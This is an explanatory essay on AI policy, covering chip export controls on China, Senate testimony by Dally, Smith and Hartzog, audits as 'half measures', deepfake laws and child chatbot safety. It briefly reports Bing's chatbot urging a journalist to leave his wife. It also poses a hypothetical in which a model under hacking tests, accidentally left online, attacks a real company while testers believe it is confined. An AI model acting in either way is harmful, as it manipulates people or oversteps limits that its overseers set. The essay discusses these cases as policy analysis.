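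To obey the remote-access rule, a data centre has to know who its customers are and who owns them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that the government could not enforce even its existing controls without a know-your-customer scheme.

By December, American companies were selling China very little. Nvidia had announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales there, and the Chinese government was blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Information and The New York Times.

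### Whether the controls slowed China

China has far less computing power than it would need to match the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an advanced chip from 2022. That was 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain, but even the top of their range, 141,000, would be only about 12%.

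*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. It attributes Huawei's difficulty in catching up partly to American export controls, though Nvidia would probably have led without them. Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, as Chinese production grows. Chip performance would then increasingly become Huawei's main problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

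Dally was therefore wrong about chokepoints, at least for these years. Several companies can design an AI chip, but they depend on a few suppliers. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory produced outside China, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia also depends on a few suppliers. When Hawley asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's supplies, Dally replied in *Questions for the Record* that the company would have to find other sources for "a wide range of components and services". He recommended secure access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and open markets for American firms.

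The controls have had much less effect on China's models than on its chip production. Parekh relays an estimate by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers had kept up partly by smuggling in Nvidia chips, renting them abroad and training their own models on the output of American ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put the computing power China rented remotely that year at the equivalent of a million H100s, about twelve times that of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

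Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have moved. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that the supply chain was very complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

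In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling on its own. He repeated the main idea behind Dally's case, that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, wanted to stop Chinese access to advanced chips completely. He said that if such chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

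Dally's prediction about software is slowly starting to come true. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Chinese developers have made more progress in running finished models on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Chinese programmers will need Nvidia's chips less as they do more of this work on Huawei's, though part of the pressure to switch comes from their own government.

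### Whether chip controls can make AI safe

Slowing China would not by itself make AI safe. Export controls can keep chips from a foreign army or surveillance agency, and they may give the United States more time to write safety rules. But they do not require American companies to test their models, and they cannot recall a model already published. Running a published model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

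For this reason Dally wanted international rules, but he overstated the case when he wrote that such rules would be ineffective unless every major power took part. The United States can set standards for medical software in its own hospitals without China's agreement. Wider agreement matters more if a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, because one country that allowed its release could endanger all the others. Smith expected cooperation to start among like-minded governments, whose rules would at least cover much of the market.

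Dally was also less worried than some of the senators about AI escaping human control. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He reasoned that developers decide what to train a model to do, and that a model can affect only what people connect its outputs to. A model that answers questions might explain how to fly an aircraft, he said, but it could not take one over. He added that for any critical use, there should be a human between the model's output and the possible harm.

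Blumenthal remarked that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally explained that he had not meant all autonomous AI, which already drove vehicles. But that example shows the limits of his safeguard, because a self-driving car often has to brake before a person could approve it. A model can also do harm through text alone. Hawley reminded Smith that Bing's chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife.

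Dally's own written testimony contained a more serious difficulty. He warned that frontier models, meaning a coming generation much more capable than ChatGPT, might have unexpected abilities that were hard to detect. A developer who does not know what a model can do cannot be sure which systems are safe to connect it to. Connecting a model to the internet carries little risk if it can only summarise web pages, but much more if it can also break into computers.

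Suppose a company is testing how well a model can break into computers. The testers believe the model is confined to a simulation, but a configuration mistake has left it connected to the internet. The model could then attack a real company's systems while the testers think the target is simulated.

Dally would still be right that the model could reach only what it was connected to. But he also wrote that an AI "resides exactly where we put it", and these testers would be wrong about where they had put it. A human supervisor who made the same mistake might approve every step.

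## Hartzog's case that transparency and audits are not enough

Smith and Dally described safeguards that their companies already used. Nvidia, for example, tested some of its models for bias, so that they would not treat every doctor as a man. Hartzog thought such safeguards were worth having, but warned the senators that Congress might require them and do nothing more.

Hartzog called these half measures. Hirono asked him about the term later in the hearing, during a discussion of election deepfakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he answered that half measures are insufficient and can also give people the illusion that they have done enough. He said the "pivotal point" was that they leave in place the business model and financial incentives behind the problem.

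### How a company can pass an audit and still do harm

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) listed audits, assessments and certifications as typical half measures. He wrote that companies had reduced similar requirements in privacy law to "a managerial box-checking exercise" that protected businesses built on surveillance.

Suppose a company sells software that watches workers through their webcams and scores their moods. The law requires it to document its training data, publish its error rates and hire an auditor every year. The company does all three, and the auditor confirms that the paperwork is complete and gives the company a certificate it can show customers. An employer can still sack somebody over a bad score, because nobody had to ask whether employers should score moods at all.

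Some laws require even less. In 2023 California ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems used by state agencies, including a description of the measures, "if any", that reduce the risk of biased decisions. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues point out in *Against AI Half Measures*, a 2025 article that expands on the testimony, that the law does not require agencies to take any such measures. An agency could comply by reporting that it had none.

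### Transparency, bias, ethics and choice

The written testimony discusses four half measures, starting with transparency. Hartzog agreed that people have a right to know how AI systems make decisions about them, but someone who learns why software refused them a flat may still have no way to challenge the decision. He cited ten limits of transparency that the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford identified. For example, a company can hide damaging facts by publishing too much, and even a system's creators may not understand how it works.

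Reducing bias is difficult partly because people disagree about what fairness means. If 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay it, a perfectly accurate system would approve the two groups at different rates. To approve 50 from each, the lender would have to turn away ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to choose the definition of fairness, because companies would pick whichever one suited them.

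He also claimed that accurate AI systems are, "if anything, more dangerous". A government that wants to track protesters has little use for facial recognition that often confuses faces. If engineers fix the errors so that the system works equally well on everybody, the government can track every protester. His claim is too broad, since a more accurate cancer test is better, and errors in facial recognition can put innocent people in jail. But he was right that improving a system does not help the people it is meant to control.

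Hartzog was harshest about ethical principles. Companies readily promise to avoid things they never planned to do, he wrote, but say nothing about the dubious products that make them money. In the later article, he and his colleagues extend this criticism to government task forces. They acknowledge that one in Connecticut led to a serious AI bill, but consider it an exception.

The fourth half measure is giving individuals more control, for example by asking for their consent before using their data. People can choose only from the options a company offers, and the company can design the screen so that most people click "I agree". Even well-informed choices may not collectively produce a good result for society. Hartzog wanted the law to protect people whatever they clicked. By this standard, the provision in the senators' framework to give people control over their personal data was also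 a half measure.

### Liability, loyalty and bans

In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan noted that Hartzog was asking Congress to go further than the framework. Hartzog's first recommendation was to regulate how companies design AI, because he rejected the idea that technology is neutral and only its users can be bad. Dally wanted to regulate mainly how people use AI.

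Hartzog suggested two existing legal theories for holding companies liable. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm caused by a defective design, even if it built the product as planned. Under consumer protection law, a company can be responsible for supplying others with the means to deceive people. A company selling a voice-cloning tool that seemed made for fraud could be liable along with the fraudsters.

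Courts have begun to test the first theory. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for those claims. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Hartzog also wanted companies to owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people who depend on them, as doctors and lawyers already do. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and a duty of confidentiality limits what it can do with people's secrets. A duty of loyalty forbids it to profit by acting against the interests of the people who depend on it. If a chatbot steered people in debt towards an expensive lender because the lender paid for referrals, its maker would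 breach that duty, even if the terms of service mentioned the arrangement.

It is hard to decide what somebody's best interests are, so Hartzog and colleagues propose doing it in two steps. Congress would first ban designs and uses of data that substantially conflict with a person's best interests. Lawmakers and courts would then add specific rules for the situations in which betrayal is most tempting. For example, the rules might be strict about using health data for marketing but looser about using it for medical research. Individuals could also sue. American courts often dismiss privacy cases when nobody can show a concrete loss, but the article argues that the betrayal itself could count as the harm.

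Hartzog's last recommendation was to ban some uses of AI outright. At the hearing he named four:

- emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings from their faces or voices;
- biometric surveillance in public places, such as identifying passers-by from their faces;
- predictive policing, which forecasts who will commit crimes or where;
- social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly.

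The written testimony added fully automated hiring and firing. Hartzog did not want to ban AI in general, but he objected that lawmakers who go straight to writing safeguards never ask whether a system should exist at all. The article's example is a 2024 Maryland law on police use of facial recognition, which may contain useful limits but also makes the practice look legitimate.

He has since become more pessimistic. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which he and his colleague Jessica Silbey released in December 2025, argues that AI systems weaken expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. In their view, this damages courts, universities and the press even when the systems work as intended. An audit seems unlikely to detect that kind of harm, but a ban to prevent it would also be hard to write.

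### When a full measure turns into a half measure

The term "half measure" is difficult to apply, as Hirono suspected, because almost any single rule is insufficient on its own. Even a ban needs enforcement. Hartzog and colleagues try to make the term more precise by separating half measures that lawmakers can usefully combine with stronger rules, such as transparency, from ineffective ones, such as voluntary ethics codes. But at one point they describe their own recommended remedies as "meaningful AI Half Measures", which suggests that the boundary was not entirely clear to them either.

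Connecticut's 2024 AI bill shows how easily compliance procedures can weaken a strong rule. It would have given companies a duty of care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. But courts would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had completed the required assessments, notices and other procedures, which were largely paperwork. Anyone suing would have had to rebut that presumption. The bill passed the state senate, then died under the threat of a veto.

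Hartzog's definition is most useful for testing a proposal by asking whether the company would still profit from the harmful practice after complying. In the webcam example it would, so the audit is a half measure. The test is harder to apply when the harm does not come from a company's business model, as with election deepfakes.

### Election deepfakes

Klobuchar's bill to ban election deepfakes made an exception for satire. When she asked Hartzog about the bill, he said prohibiting deceptive advertisements was critical, subject to constitutional protections for free expression.

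Dally preferred disclosure to a ban, which he thought would set "a dangerous precedent" because AI-generated content is speech. Smith asked the senators to imagine that somebody had used AI to change the words in a real video of a presidential candidate's speech. A company could take the video down or relabel it. Smith leaned towards relabelling because he was nervous about the company acting as a censor. He and Blumenthal agreed that foreign governments interfering in American elections did not deserve the same protection.

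Smith and Dally both wanted technology that would help people tell real recordings from fake ones. Provenance systems identify the real ones. A camera attaches a digital signature when it records a video, and software can later check whether anyone has altered the file. AI systems can also watermark the images they make by adding a signal that identifies them as artificial. Dally recommended using both provenance systems and watermarks.

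Neither would stop a determined liar. Someone making a deepfake can choose a tool that adds no watermark, and a missing signature proves little because most genuine videos don't have one. Provenance would be most useful to a candidate or news organisation trying to prove a recording is real. A law California passed in 2025 will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer users a provenance mark from 2028.

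Blumenthal pointed out that during a campaign, any correction would have to come within minutes or hours. By then Hartzog had become more cautious about bans. He said he was nervous about prohibiting political speech, but also worried that disclosure alone would be a half measure. He suggested looking at the advertising systems that reward people for spreading lies. These remarks are consistent with his earlier answer if he meant to ban only a narrow class of deceptive advertisements, but he did not specify the limits of that class.

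California has had trouble drawing that line. In 2024 it banned deceptive AI content about candidates near an election, required labels on satire, and ordered large platforms to remove or label deceptive posts. A federal judge blocked most of the ban that October, noting that the label required on satire would be large enough to fill the screen in many videos. In August 2025 he struck down the ban because it violated the First Amendment and the platform rules because they conflicted with Section 230. Klobuchar's bill cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but has not become law.

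Sexual deepfakes have been much easier to prohibit. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A label makes an election deepfake much less deceptive, but a fake naked picture humiliates its subject even if everybody knows it is fake. Banning such pictures also does not require judges to decide which political claims are misleading. A bright-line rule is easier to justify when disclosure would not prevent the harm and the banned material contributes little to public debate.

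### Children and Bing Chat

Hawley wanted a bright-line rule for children. He asked Smith to raise Bing Chat's minimum age from 13 to 18 and verify users' ages. When Smith called age "a very red line", Hawley said that was why he liked it.

Smith did not want to stop an eighth-grader from using the chatbot to learn algebra. He described a plan in South Korea for digital textbooks with AI tutors in maths, coding and English. He said Microsoft tried to keep the chatbot safe by using software called a classifier to identify dangerous requests, such as questions about suicide. Further instructions then made the chatbot refuse or direct the person to help.

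Hawley brought up the New York Times journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith answered that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft fixed the problem the next day. He said Microsoft, unlike social media companies, had the will to fix things in hours or days. Hawley objected that somebody had to suffer the failure first: "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig."

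Hawley had the stronger argument here. Quick repairs work well for embarrassing answers, but they come too late for a child who has already followed dangerous advice. Smith's algebra example was also a weak defence of Bing Chat, which would talk about almost anything. A school could offer 13-year-olds a maths tutor without giving them a general chatbot.

In its written answers, Microsoft kept the age limit at 13. It said young people could use generative AI to learn and to prepare for future jobs, and it had weighed the risks before launch. Children under 13 needed a parent's consent to open an account, and even then could not use the full chatbot. But Microsoft did not describe any check that would catch a 12-year-old who claimed to be older. For its Xbox games service, it was testing a stricter system that matched an adult's selfie to a government identity document, and it said such checks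 needed more research because of the risk to privacy.

The age of 13 comes from a 1998 law on collecting children's data online. Microsoft did not explain why the risks of a chatbot became acceptable at 13 instead of 16.

In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional relationships) for anyone under 18. Companies would have to verify users' ages rather than simply accept a date of birth. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages minors to commit suicide or engage in sexual conduct. The following month, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters, so at least one company thought an age limit was workable.

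Companion chatbots are hard to define because a general chatbot can both help with homework and act as a girlfriend. A narrow definition would probably miss Bing Chat, but a broad one might stop children from using a chatbot to learn algebra. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill in October 2025 because he feared it would end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether. He signed a milder law requiring companion chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products.

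Lawmakers can avoid some of this trouble by banning conduct instead of a type of product. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill in July 2026 that would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The rule on self-harm could apply to users of every age, so a company would not need to know who was a child, but it would still need some way to tell for the rule on romance.

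Age checks should trouble Hartzog in particular, because a company may have to check everybody to find the children, which means collecting faces or identity documents from millions of adults. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against both age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Those would be less intrusive, but parental controls help least when parents don't know their child is using a chatbot.

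Congress has been slow to settle the question. On 5 August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that the committee's approval of that bill, one of the four, was unanimous. Earlier versions of the bill gave online platforms a duty of care towards children, one of the remedies Hartzog recommends. The GUARD Act had not become law by early December. States have moved faster. By Ambrose's count, their legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August.

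### Bans in Europe, disclosure in California

The European Union has come closest to following Hartzog's advice. Its AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most of the bans are narrower than the ones he proposed.

| Practice Hartzog wanted to ban | Rule in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
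| Biometric surveillance in public | Ban on live identification by police, with exceptions such as finding missing people or stopping a terrorist attack |
| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Social scoring | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Fully automated hiring and firing | No outright ban; duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

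The exceptions address the objection that bans can stop useful systems. A total ban on emotion recognition might rule out a tool that helps an autistic person read other people's expressions. But each exception also makes the ban less clear-cut, and police who want to use live facial recognition can now choose from a list of permitted reasons.

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a further ban, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The European Commission announced this in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment that added the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and record-keeping, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's bans therefore took effect well before these duties. This gives Hartzog's case some support, because companies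 can obey a simple prohibition without waiting for detailed technical standards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, as Hartzog had recommended. It does not allow the state to stop a release, which makes it a half measure by his definition. But a developer that breaks its own published safety plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes enforceable some of the voluntary promises that Hartzog distrusted, although a company can still promise little in its plan.

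Kennedy also favored starting with disclosure, and asked whether people had a right to know that a "robot" had produced what they were reading. Smith said yes for sound, pictures and video, but was less sure about text that a person had drafted with AI and then edited. Hartzog first said that it depended on the context, and agreed only after Kennedy asked for a straight answer.

A good argument for Kennedy's order is that lawmakers cannot ban a dangerous practice they have never heard of, and incident reports like California's may show them what to forbid. Hartzog replies that American privacy law has relied on this kind of procedure for 25 years and has been "a spectacular failure". He wrote that while lawmakers were asking for transparency and consent in facial recognition, companies were collecting every face they could find on the open web. By the time lawmakers have enough evidence for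 a ban, an industry may depend on the practice and have the money to defend it.
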